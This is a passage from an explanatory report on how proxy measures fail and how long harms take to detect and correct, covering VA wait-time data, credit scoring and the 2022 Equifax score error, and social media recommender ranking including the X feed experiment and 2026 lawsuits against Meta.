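Removing the goal did not make the data reliable. Federal News Network's *GAO's veteran wait time reports differ vastly from VA's* describes a later GAO check on 180 newly enrolled veterans at six medical centres. For the 120 who had received care, average waits ranged from 22 to 71 days. The VA was reporting that nearly 97 percent of veterans got an appointment within 30 days, though the two figures cover different groups of patients. Health Data Management's *GAO calls into question reliability of VA wait-time data* reports that the GAO told Congress the data were still unreliable after the VA launched a website in 2017 to publish waits.

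### Which harms could still be undone

The waiting lists were the easiest thing to repair. Between 29 May and 10 June 2014, a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) call centre worked through a list of about 3,070 Phoenix veterans who might need appointments, and classed 11 cases as urgent and another 146 as needing an appointment within a week. By mid-August, the VA had contacted more than 5,000 veterans in Phoenix, scheduled 2,300 appointments there and made 2,713 referrals to outside providers. It had also cut its national electronic waiting list by 57 percent. The VA could have done this years earlier, because the names had been in computer records and on paper all along.

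The call centre could not reach about 1,000 of the veterans after three attempts each. Its list included 41 people who had already died, and the calls revealed another 19 deaths. These deaths do not show that waiting killed anyone, since many of the VA's patients are old or ill.

A late appointment could undo most of the harm to a patient whose condition had not worsened. The inspectors examined the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not conclusively say that delays had caused the deaths. They also identified 40 people who had died while on the official list. A whistleblower had alleged the same number of deaths, but the match did not prove the allegation about their cause. Most of the delays apparently did no serious medical harm that showed in the records, but a review of records may miss an illness that nobody had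 diagnosed.

The reversibility window had closed before any audit could help patients who died because of a delay, went blind because a clinic cancelled a follow-up, or had a disease that became untreatable while their diagnosis was overdue. Quicker recognition of the problems at Stafford or Phoenix could still have protected later patients.

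## Credit scoring

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt, usually within the next two years. Most American scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher number means less risk. Credit bureaus such as Equifax collect payment records from lenders, and a formula from a company such as FICO turns each person's record into a score. Lenders use scores to decide whom to accept and how much to charge. The score is only a proxy for whether someone can repay a particular loan, because it leaves out the person's salary and the size of the loan.

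### What lenders gained

Before scoring, loan officers judged applicants one at a time, which was slow, inconsistent and open to prejudice. In *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) studied a large car-finance company that switched to automated scoring. Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, partly because the company screened out risky borrowers and partly because it could lend more to safe ones. Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) compared human underwriters with an automated system from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. The system, which used credit records and other facts about the loan, predicted defaults more accurately and approved more applicants, especially from underserved groups. Freddie Mac had an interest in that result, but together the two studies make it hard to argue that lenders should have kept to human judgment.

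Scores also made loans easier to sell. An investor who has never met a borrower can price thousands of mortgages from a few standard numbers, so lenders can bundle their loans and sell them, a practice called securitization. Bhidé (2017) argues that limiting the information lenders use helps make this possible on a large scale. A loan officer might know that an applicant's employer is about to close, but that knowledge does not raise the price an investor will pay, so the lender has less reason to collect it.

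### Loans on either side of 620

In the mid-1990s Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae began advising lenders to use credit scores. Their research linked about half of all defaults to borrowers with scores below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*, and 620 became a common cutoff.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. They examined securitized subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) and focused on those made with little proof of income. People with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so their loans should default at almost the same rate. But lenders made many more loans just above 620, and those loans defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often than the ones just below. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders checked borrowers less carefully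 when they expected to sell the loan easily.

Borrowers with a better credit score can default more often if the lender screens lower-scoring applicants more closely. Suppose 1,000 people apply with a score of 621 and another 1,000 with a score of 619, and 100 in each group would default if approved. The lender approves everyone with 621, which is above its cutoff, and 10 percent of those loans default. For applicants with 619, it phones employers and checks bank statements, then refuses 200 people, including 35 who would have defaulted. Of the 800 loans it makes to this group, 65 default, or 8.1 percent, so the default rate is 23 percent higher above the cutoff than below it.

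Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, accept that lenders checked less above the cutoff but dispute the reason. They traced the cutoffs to guidelines for lenders, not for the investors buying the loans. They also found that lenders changed their checks at a cutoff even where the chance of selling the loan stayed the same. Extra checks cost money, so a lender might sensibly save them for applicants with low scores, whether or not it plans to sell the loans.

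Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to low-documentation loans. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) rejected that defence. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012), a follow-up that included loans banks had kept, again found that securitization affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans, particularly on information that lenders did not report to investors.

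The jump at 620 therefore shows that a score can replace other checks, but not that the replacement was a mistake. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the jump also cannot show that securitization caused the replacement.

### Default models that stopped working

Better evidence of harm comes from models that predicted mortgage defaults. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studied securitized subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. As securitization grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors. A model fitted to loans from the early years, when securitization was low, systematically underpredicted defaults in the later years, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

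A statistician who studies the invented lender's carefully checked loans finds that 8.1 percent of borrowers with a score near 620 default. If the lender stops checking, the default rate at that score rises to 10 percent. The formula and the borrowers' scores stay the same, but the lender now accepts people it would have refused. Hennessy and Goodhart analyzed borrowers who manipulate their own data to suit a formula. In this example, the lender's change in behaviour is enough to make the model's predictions inaccurate, even if no borrower falsifies anything.

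Rising house prices probably delayed detection, since a borrower who could not keep up could sell the house or take out a new loan against it. Falling prices removed those options, which explains much of the wave of defaults that followed. Given how far prices fell, borrowers defaulted much as earlier mortgage research implied they would. Default models have also failed when private securitization barely existed. Reliance on scores made the lending worse, but it was only one of several causes of the crisis.

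| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advise lenders to use credit scores |
| October 2006 | Federal bank regulators warn against relying on scores instead of verifying income |
| August 2007 | Subprime default forecasts start to go badly wrong |
| November 2007 | Keys and colleagues complete the first version of their 620 study |
| October 2009 | A Federal Reserve rule makes lenders verify income for higher-priced mortgages |
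| January 2014 | A broader rule requires lenders to check that borrowers can repay |

If the regulators' guidance of October 2006 counts as recognition, the detection lag was about 11 years. The harmful part of that period was shorter, because low-documentation loans were rare at first. Keys, Piskorski and colleagues describe how these loans became common as private securitization expanded. The guidance was also a weak form of recognition, because it did not bind the independent companies that made many subprime loans. The response took another three years, and by then most subprime lending had collapsed.

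A household that can't afford its mortgage can still recover if the lender cuts the interest rate or extends the loan. Foreclosure usually ends that possibility because the lender takes the house and sells it to someone else. Foreclosures had been rising for more than two years when the federal government started a large programme in March 2009 to subsidize changes to loan terms. Millions of families lost their homes during the crisis. Money could compensate them for only some of the loss, since it could not restore their years in a neighbourhood or a child's place at a school. The foreclosures also went into their credit records and lowered the scores that lenders used to judge their next applications.

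### Three weeks of wrong scores at Equifax

Equifax found and fixed a much simpler problem within weeks, but many of its consequences remained. On 17 March 2022, the company changed the code on a server that calculated scores. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, the new code counted from a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring formulas then used wrong information about, for example, whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card.

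According to the CFPB, the fault ended on 8 April, 22 days after it began. Equifax (2022) at first gave 6 April. Using the company's analysis, the CFPB reports that more than 600,000 consumers received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. Equifax had said that just under 300,000 consumers had scores that shifted by at least 25 points in either direction, so the fault may have raised many scores as well.

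Lenders learned about the fault later than Equifax did. Equifax's chief executive dates the discovery to April in his *Open Letter from Mark Begor*. In June he told investors that the company had been working with customers for five or six weeks. The trade press reported the problem on 27 May, seven weeks after the later of the two repair dates. By then, Equifax was telling resellers of its reports that about 12 percent of mortgage scores from the affected server were wrong, mostly by 10 points or less, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022). Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error* (2022) describes Fannie Mae as "recently informed" on 1 June. Equifax posted its public statement on 2 August, almost four months after the repair.

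A shift of a few points often makes no difference to a lender's decision, but it can matter a great deal near a cutoff, and lenders had already acted on the wrong scores. In a letter, *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), Fannie Mae told lenders that they did not have to reassess affected loans solely because of the fault. It would still buy those loans and would recalculate its fees to lenders using corrected scores. This was reasonable for borrowers who already had a loan, since reopening the decision could have threatened it. But the letter covered only loans already made, so it did not help people whom lenders had refused.

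Some of those people could apply again, but the average rate on a new 30-year mortgage rose from about 4.2 percent in mid-March to about 5 percent in early August. Anyone who waited for the public statement faced the higher rate and might have lost the house they wanted to another buyer. For a family trying to buy a particular house, the reversibility window could be a few days.

Correcting the records took longer than fixing the code. In March 2022 Equifax introduced a separate error that duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. It fixed the cause on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the clean-up it found 10,000 more duplicates, some dating back to January 2020.

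The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million in January 2025 for the wrong scores and for its handling of disputes over many years. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting the findings. In August 2026 a court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement for about four million people (Orrick, *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement*, 2026). Equifax denies breaking the law. The final hearing is scheduled for 22 January 2027 (ConsumerAffairs, *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors*, 2026).

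If all four million people claimed, each would receive $25 before legal fees. If a wrong score raised the rate on a $300,000, 30-year mortgage from 5 to 5.25 percent, the borrower would pay an extra $46 a month, or more than $2,200 over four years. Actual payouts may be higher than $25 because many people will not claim, but everyone with a valid claim will be treated the same, even if one person lost a house because of the fault and another lost nothing.

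### Errors and disputes in ordinary files

The Equifax fault affected so many people at once that someone was likely to notice, but most errors affect one person. For a report to Congress in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 consumers review their files at the three main bureaus. About a quarter found at least one potentially important error, and about 5 percent had errors serious enough that correcting them could have made a loan cheaper.

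Federal law lets most negative entries stay on a credit report for seven years, and bankruptcies for ten. A debt that belongs to someone else can therefore lower a person's score for years if nobody challenges it. The lender that reported the debt may believe it is genuine, and the bureau cannot easily tell whether it is, so these errors are found mainly when consumers check their own files.

A consumer who finds an error files a dispute, and the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month. In most disputes about a debt, it reduces the complaint to one or two numeric codes and sends them, with any supporting documents it has accepted, to the company that reported the debt. That company replies with a two-digit code confirming, changing or deleting the entry. The CFPB found that Equifax accepted the great majority of replies without review, even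 when the consumer's documents contradicted them.

Under this procedure, the source of the disputed information decides whether it is wrong. Equifax also let some deleted entries return, for example when a lender sold an old debt to a new collector. Consumers who complained repeatedly risked having their disputes treated as frivolous. As a result, even a consumer who noticed an error within a day could be unable to correct it. The CFPB dates these failures to at least October 2017, more than seven years before its order. It found that Equifax had recognized internally that it lacked a proper procedure for spotting repeat disputes but had not paid to create one.

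Accurate files can disadvantage people too. The Federal Reserve told Congress in 2007 that Black and Hispanic Americans had lower average scores than white Americans, although scores predicted repayment within every group. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that scores were less precise for historically underserved groups, largely because their files contained less information. A reliable borrower with a thin file is harder to distinguish from an unreliable one, so a lender may refuse both.

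### Applicants who leave no repayment record

When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, it doesn't find out, because there is no loan to repay. Its records can therefore show when its scores are too generous, since bad loans eventually default, but not when they are too harsh. The lender may then retrain its model on those records and preserve the mistake.

A common workaround is to assume that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted applicants with the same score. The 620 studies show why this assumption is weak. People whom a lender refused after extra checks may differ from those it approved in ways the score does not capture. A lender can also look up how rejected applicants repaid loans from other companies, but this works only for those who found credit elsewhere. They were probably safer than the rest and may have borrowed on different terms.

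Approving some applicants at random gives clearer evidence. Suppose a model assigns a group of applicants a 20 percent chance of default, so the lender refuses them, but their true rate is 12 percent. If the lender approves 400 of them at random, the model predicts 80 defaults, and about 48 occur. Chance would typically shift the count by only about eight, so the lender would have strong evidence that the model overestimated the group's risk. But the result would take perhaps two years to arrive, and about 48 people would have taken on debts they could not repay. Small loans and lenient terms can limit that harm, but they also make the test less informative about ordinary loans.

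Lenders sometimes get a similar test without planning one. If they assign applications to loan officers at random, they can compare strict officers with lenient ones and see how the additional borrowers approved by the lenient officers repay. Equifax's fault may have created another such test by mistakenly raising some scores above lenders' cutoffs. Those lenders may have approved people they would normally have refused, and would now have records of their repayments.

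### New score models and rules

For decades Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a single model, now called Classic FICO. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approved two replacements in October 2022, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. Both track how a borrower's balances change over time and can use rent payments. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), lenders began using VantageScore 4.0 in a limited rollout on 22 April 2026, and it became available to all approved lenders on 9 September. National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul* (2026) reports that the initial rollout was limited to 50 lenders.

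*FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) reports that 37 percent of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system carried a VantageScore by September. Pilot lenders should deliver the first FICO 10T loans in December 2027, though FHFA may change the dates. From January 2027, the Federal Housing Administration will accept both models for the loans it insures.

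The limited rollout of VantageScore lasted 20 weeks, which was long enough to find software problems, but few new mortgages default so soon. FHFA also relied on tests with past loans, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published historical scores for loans they acquired from April 2013 onward. These data include only people whom lenders approved, so they cannot directly show how the new models would perform on people whom lenders refused under Classic FICO. FICO's *Myth or Fact* claims that FICO 10T could expand mortgage approvals by 5 percent without extra risk, but that claim needs evidence about the people who were refused.

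The models can disagree sharply about the same borrower. Once quotes a mortgage company executive who described borrowers with a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that could save them thousands of dollars. People with long credit histories may do worse under VantageScore. Lenders may choose either model for each loan, so they have a reason to submit the more favourable score. Suppose the two scores are on a common scale, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ. The higher score then overstates the borrower's true standing by σ/√π on average, or about 11 points if σ is 20. The real effect should be smaller because both models use the same credit files. On 30 September 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adjusted their fees to align prices across the models, but lenders can still choose between the two scores for each borrower.

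Federal rules on the data and on disparities have meanwhile loosened. In July 2025, a court struck down a CFPB rule against medical debt in credit reports, at the joint request of the CFPB and the rule's opponents (CFPB, *Prohibition on Creditors and Consumer Reporting Agencies Concerning Medical Information (Regulation V)*). That October, the CFPB said that federal law generally overrides state limits on what credit reports may contain (National Law Review, *CFPB Issues Interpretive Rule Asserting Federal Preemption*, 2025).

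In April 2026 the CFPB removed "disparate impact" from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a policy that disadvantaged a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision of lenders and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

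A scoring formula can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, so a search for intent is likely to miss the problem. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Those laws still give mortgage lenders a strong reason to test. The Fair Housing Act generally does not cover car loans or credit cards, so detecting disparate impact in those products now depends more on state regulators and on lenders' willingness to examine their own decisions.

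## Recommender ranking

Social media sites once showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Most now use a recommender, a program that chooses and orders posts for each person, often including posts from accounts the person does not follow. Companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning how likely someone is to like a post, comment on it, share it or keep watching. Up to a point, engagement is a reasonable proxy for what people find worth seeing, since they seldom respond to posts that bore them. But people also respond to posts that make them angry, and they sometimes keep scrolling when they would rather stop.

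### How a feed scores posts

For each post that could appear, a model estimates the chance p that this particular person will respond in each of several ways. The program multiplies each chance by a weight w, which the company chooses, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose a site weights a like at 1, an emoji reaction at 3 and a comment at 10. These weights and the two posts in the table are invented. The last column shows the scores if the site cuts the weight of a comment to 2.

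| Post | Like | Reaction | Comment | Score, comment weight 10 | Score, comment weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| An angry post about a new bus lane | 5% | 6% | 5% | 0.73 | 0.33 |

The angry post ranks first by a wide margin with the higher weight, but the photo narrowly beats it with the lower one, even though the person's interests are the same in both cases. Every comment also counts the same toward the score, whether it is a congratulation or an insult.

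People who write posts for a living soon notice which ones spread. In Hennessy and Goodhart's simple model of manipulation, raising an input's weight from 2 to 10 leads people to distort that input five times as much and inflates their scores 25 times as much. A site that rewards comments heavily will therefore get more posts designed to provoke comments.

### Facebook's 2018 change and Meta's internal records

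In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Employees raised warnings internally, and the company changed the weights several times. The public learned about these warnings in 2021, about three years after the launch.

The date the problem became public is little help in measuring the detection lag, because warnings had circulated inside the company earlier and only the company could change the weights. Changes to the weights are also weak evidence that the company had recognized the problem. A company may cut a weight because it accepts that the ranking is doing harm, because spammers have learned to exploit the weight, or because a different weight keeps people on the site longer.

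Court records give firmer dates for a different problem, the way Meta's recommendations affected children. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites several internal documents.

| Date | What Meta's employees recorded |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Instagram recommends similar accounts to users who follow minors, and 26 percent of the people it recommends to "groomers" are teenagers |
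| May 2020 | A presentation links fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent |
| October 2020 | An employee writes that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of the adult–minor connections that broke the rules |
| August 2022 | 18.3 percent of teenagers who use Instagram in a given week show behaviour associated with problematic use, and 7.4 percent use it late enough to be likely to lose sleep |

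Recommender ranking can cause harm that nobody intended. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, and that this applied equally to an adult whose interest was little girls. Similarly, if a teenager lost an hour of sleep to the product, that hour would appear as a gain in time spent.

The documents show what some employees had measured and recorded. They do not establish who could have changed the features or what those people believed. The 18.3 percent figure also depends on how Meta's researchers defined problematic use. Meta disputes the wider accusation. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports the company's statement that it had been transparent about how hard it is to find and remove bad actors, and that the claims against it misrepresented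 the facts. The judge also accepted that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit.

Even so, the internal tests took place in June 2019, more than seven years before the judge ordered Meta, in August 2026, to stop recommending minors' accounts to adults they were not connected with. As with the employment ministry's caseworkers, the information existed long before anyone outside could act on it.

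### An experiment on X

Internal documents can show that employees were worried, but they rarely show how a ranking system affected its users. The best recent evidence of those effects comes from X, formerly Twitter, which introduced a ranked feed in 2016. By 2023, users could choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, which let outside researchers run an experiment without the company's help.

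Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American X users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85 percent of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

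Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. Random assignment therefore let the researchers measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For political attitudes, a positive number means a move in a conservative direction.

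| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
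| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. The 0.12 effect on the combined index (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) would move the median person to about the 55th percentile. Among those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25 percent considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological one. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

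The problem is that a ranking system changed what people thought about public affairs, and an individual user had no practical way to notice. A more conservative opinion is not a harm in itself, and a feed that moved people to the left would raise the same problem.

Gauthier and colleagues offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, one algorithmic and one chronological. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organizations appeared 58 percent less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists appeared 27 percent more often. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts 3 percent.

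Among the 2,387 participants whose follows were analyzed, those who had switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts afterwards, especially those of conservative activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off does not remove them. The chronological feeds of participants whom the experiment had moved to the algorithm would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

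This would explain why people who switched the algorithm off did not change their views. They had probably been following accounts the algorithm recommended for years, and they kept following them.

However, the researchers switched the algorithm on for one group and off for another, and people in the smaller group had rejected the default setting. They were slightly older, more likely to have been to college, and more likely to use X for serious news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the difference in results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey did not cover. For example, someone who wants control over what they read might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly to losing it. To test persistence directly, researchers could switch the algorithm on for some chronological users, switch it off again, and keep measuring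 their views.

### Why switching a feed off may reveal nothing

If the effect does persist, the obvious test for harm in a system already in use will miss it. The test is to switch the system off for some people and compare them with everyone else, which can reveal only the part of an effect that fades once the system is off.

Suppose an algorithmic feed has shifted its users' attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, and some share of that shift persists for seven weeks after the feed is removed. The p-value that Gauthier and colleagues report for switching the feed off implies a standard error of about 0.023. We can use this standard error to calculate how often an experiment of the same size would find a statistically significant difference.

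| Share of the effect that persists | Difference between the groups | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | More than 99% |
| Half | 0.06 | 74% |
| Four-fifths | 0.024 | 18% |
| All | 0 | 5%, by luck alone |

The experiment was therefore large enough to rule out a quick and complete reversal, but it could not distinguish an effect that mostly persists from one that never existed. If a correction restores nobody, an auditor sees no change. An analyst who treats the absence of a difference as a sign of safety will make the worst mistakes about the effects that are hardest to undo.

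A comparison with people who have never used the system avoids this, just as a placebo group revealed the deaths caused by flecainide. These people become harder to find every year. Three-quarters of the participants on X were already using the algorithmic feed, and those on the chronological feed may have used it before.

The same reasoning applies to the best-known experiment on feeds, in which academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues reported no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, even though the political content people saw changed substantially and they used the sites less.

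Gauthier and colleagues point out that switching X's algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, which matches the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues. They argue that earlier exposure may have left a lasting effect that the 2020 experiment could not detect. That is possible, but the X results do not show that it happened on Facebook or Instagram. Those platforms differ from X in their users, their content and their owner's aims, so their algorithms may never have had a political effect. Switching X's algorithm on also did not change partisanship or polarization, so there is no hidden effect to explain for those outcomes. The finding by Guess and colleagues is still good evidence about what happens when existing users lose the algorithm, but it is weak evidence about what the algorithm had already done.

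Other experiments suggest that a more thorough change can reverse some effects. When researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook in 2018, the participants' political polarization fell. Deactivation also removes posts from followed accounts, which a chronological feed leaves in place. If those accounts sustain the effect, it is persistent but not permanent, and a person could undo some of it by unfollowing them. The reversibility window would then depend on which correction someone tries.

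In a study published in 2025, another team, also independent of X, used a browser extension to reorder people's algorithmic feeds without the company's cooperation. For some users it raised, and for others it lowered, posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. This changed how people felt about the other party, although turning the whole algorithm on or off had not. Switching between feeds changes news, entertainment and politics together, and some of those changes may cancel out. Reordering one kind of post is a more precise test, and it can detect an effect in people who have used the algorithm for years, if their feelings still respond to what they see.

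### The case that the harms are small or unproven

Lasting effects from earlier exposure can explain why an experiment finds no effect, but someone who believes that feeds are harmful could use this explanation to dismiss any such result. It deserves weight only where there is separate evidence of an effect, as there is on X from the people who switched the algorithm on.

That evidence is limited to one site in one summer, and the most important group had about 1,200 people. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small for an individual, and nobody knows whether it would grow or level off after seven weeks. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, found little evidence that these systems trap people in "filter bubbles" of views they already hold. Neither switch measurably changed X users' life satisfaction.

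Most of the lawsuits concern teenagers' mental health, where the evidence about ranking itself is even weaker. The New Mexico court heard that persistent feelings of sadness or hopelessness were 16 percent more common among the state's high-school students in 2023 than in 2013. Many other things changed during those years. Both sides submitted evidence that mental health depends on genes, family, friends and neighbourhoods, and one report listed gun violence, climate change and poverty among the proposed explanations for the decline. Teenagers in every state could join the same few sites, so no state can serve as an unexposed comparison. The judge nevertheless concluded, partly from psychiatrists' testimony, that problematic social media use was one cause.

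Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of technology at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that it is unclear which features do the most harm. She expects the evidence for each feature to look weaker when researchers test it separately, because the harm comes from the combination. If she is right, an experiment on ranking alone would underestimate the harm of the whole product, and changing the ranking alone might do little to reduce it.

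There is strong evidence that ranking changes what people read and whom they follow. The evidence that it changes political opinions is moderate and specific to X. The claim that ranking in particular has damaged teenagers' mental health is plausible but has much less direct support.

### The trials of 2026

Thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of deliberately designing their products to be addictive to children. The first to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman who said she became addicted as a child. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies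 filed notices of appeal in July.

Section 230, a provision of American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The jury concluded that the products had harmed one person, but its verdict did not isolate the effect of ranking.

A second Los Angeles trial ended in settlements before a jury could hear it. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), jury selection began in late October for the claims of two teenagers, who had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with both teenagers by 30 October. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Settlements may compensate the people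 harmed sooner, but they leave the disputed question of cause unanswered.

In New Mexico, a jury decided in March that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times by failing to inform young users properly about risks. At $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million. In August, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change its products for minors in the state. Among other things, Meta must hide the number of likes by default, stop most notifications at night and during school hours, and limit minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta said it would appeal. (A separate $25 billion penalty, which another New Mexico ruling imposed in October, concerned privacy and hate speech.)

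Biedscheid found that algorithmic recommendations, together with autoplay, endless scrolling and like counts, encourage addictive or problematic use by adolescents. But he ordered no change to the design of the algorithms. He considered the state's proposals too vague to measure and likely to conflict with Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. He also thought it unfair to restrict features at Meta that its competitors could keep, and wrote that rules for the whole industry had to come from the legislature or the executive.

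Biedscheid therefore accepted that there was harm but concluded that he could not properly order the correction. Meta's managers can make that correction, but the company denies wrongdoing. It is hard to say that the detection lag has ended for the ranking of teenagers' feeds, even though a court has ruled.

A settlement later in August went further on the feed itself. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* reports that Meta reached it with about four dozen states on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in California. With a separate agreement in Texas, it could cost Meta about $18 billion. According to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), Meta owes about $5 billion of this only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar measures and the larger companies agree to comparable payments. That condition addresses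 Biedscheid's worry about competitors because it gives the states a reason to press them for the same terms.

Within four months of the settlement taking effect, Meta must offer teenagers a feed that its recommendation systems do not personalize. Meta says teenagers will be able to make this feed their default and parents will be able to require it. The algorithmic feed will remain available, so the effect depends on how many families choose the alternative. On X, only 24 percent of participants were using the non-default feed.

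The X experiment also suggests that the new feed can't undo all of the old algorithm's effects. If the feed shows posts from accounts that a teenager already follows, it will include any that the old algorithm led them to follow. Meta could offer to unfollow those accounts for them at the same time, but many teenagers would not want to lose them.

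## The four cases compared

The dates for schools, hospitals, lenders and recommender feeds must follow the same rules to be comparable. For Atlanta, the deployment date is the earliest likely date of the cheating. A document counts as a first warning even if the public never saw it. Recognition has a range of dates if a lenient and a strict reading differ. The margin is negative if people could undo less than half of the harm when the correction took effect. It is mixed if this is true of one kind of harm in the episode but not another, and unknown if nobody has counted the harm.

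| Episode | Deployment | First warning | Recognition | Effective correction | Still reversible at recognition | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky's state test | 1992 | 1996 | January 1998, on a lenient reading | Not dated | Not measured | Unknown |
| Altered answers in Atlanta | 2001 | By early 2010 | July 2011 | Cheating mostly over by spring 2010, help for pupils from early 2016 | At most about three-quarters of the pupils affected in 2009 | Negative |
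| Score inflation under No Child Left Behind | January 2002 | 2000, in Texas | 2011, by a research agency only | Not dated | Not measured | Unknown |
| Emergency care at Stafford | 2001 | 2006 or April 2007 | May 2008 | Autumn 2008 to after March 2009, in part | Little, except for later patients | Negative |
| VA waiting lists | October 2010 | July 2005 to April 2010 | April 2010 (false records) to May 2014 (serious harm) | Summer 2014 | Most missed appointments, but no deaths | Mixed |
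| Mortgage default models | 1995 | October 2006 | October 2006 | October 2009 | Loans not yet in foreclosure | Mixed |
| Equifax's wrong scores | 17 March 2022 | By 8 April 2022 | By 8 April 2022 | Code by 8 April, lenders told from about May | The scores, but not every lost house purchase | Mixed |
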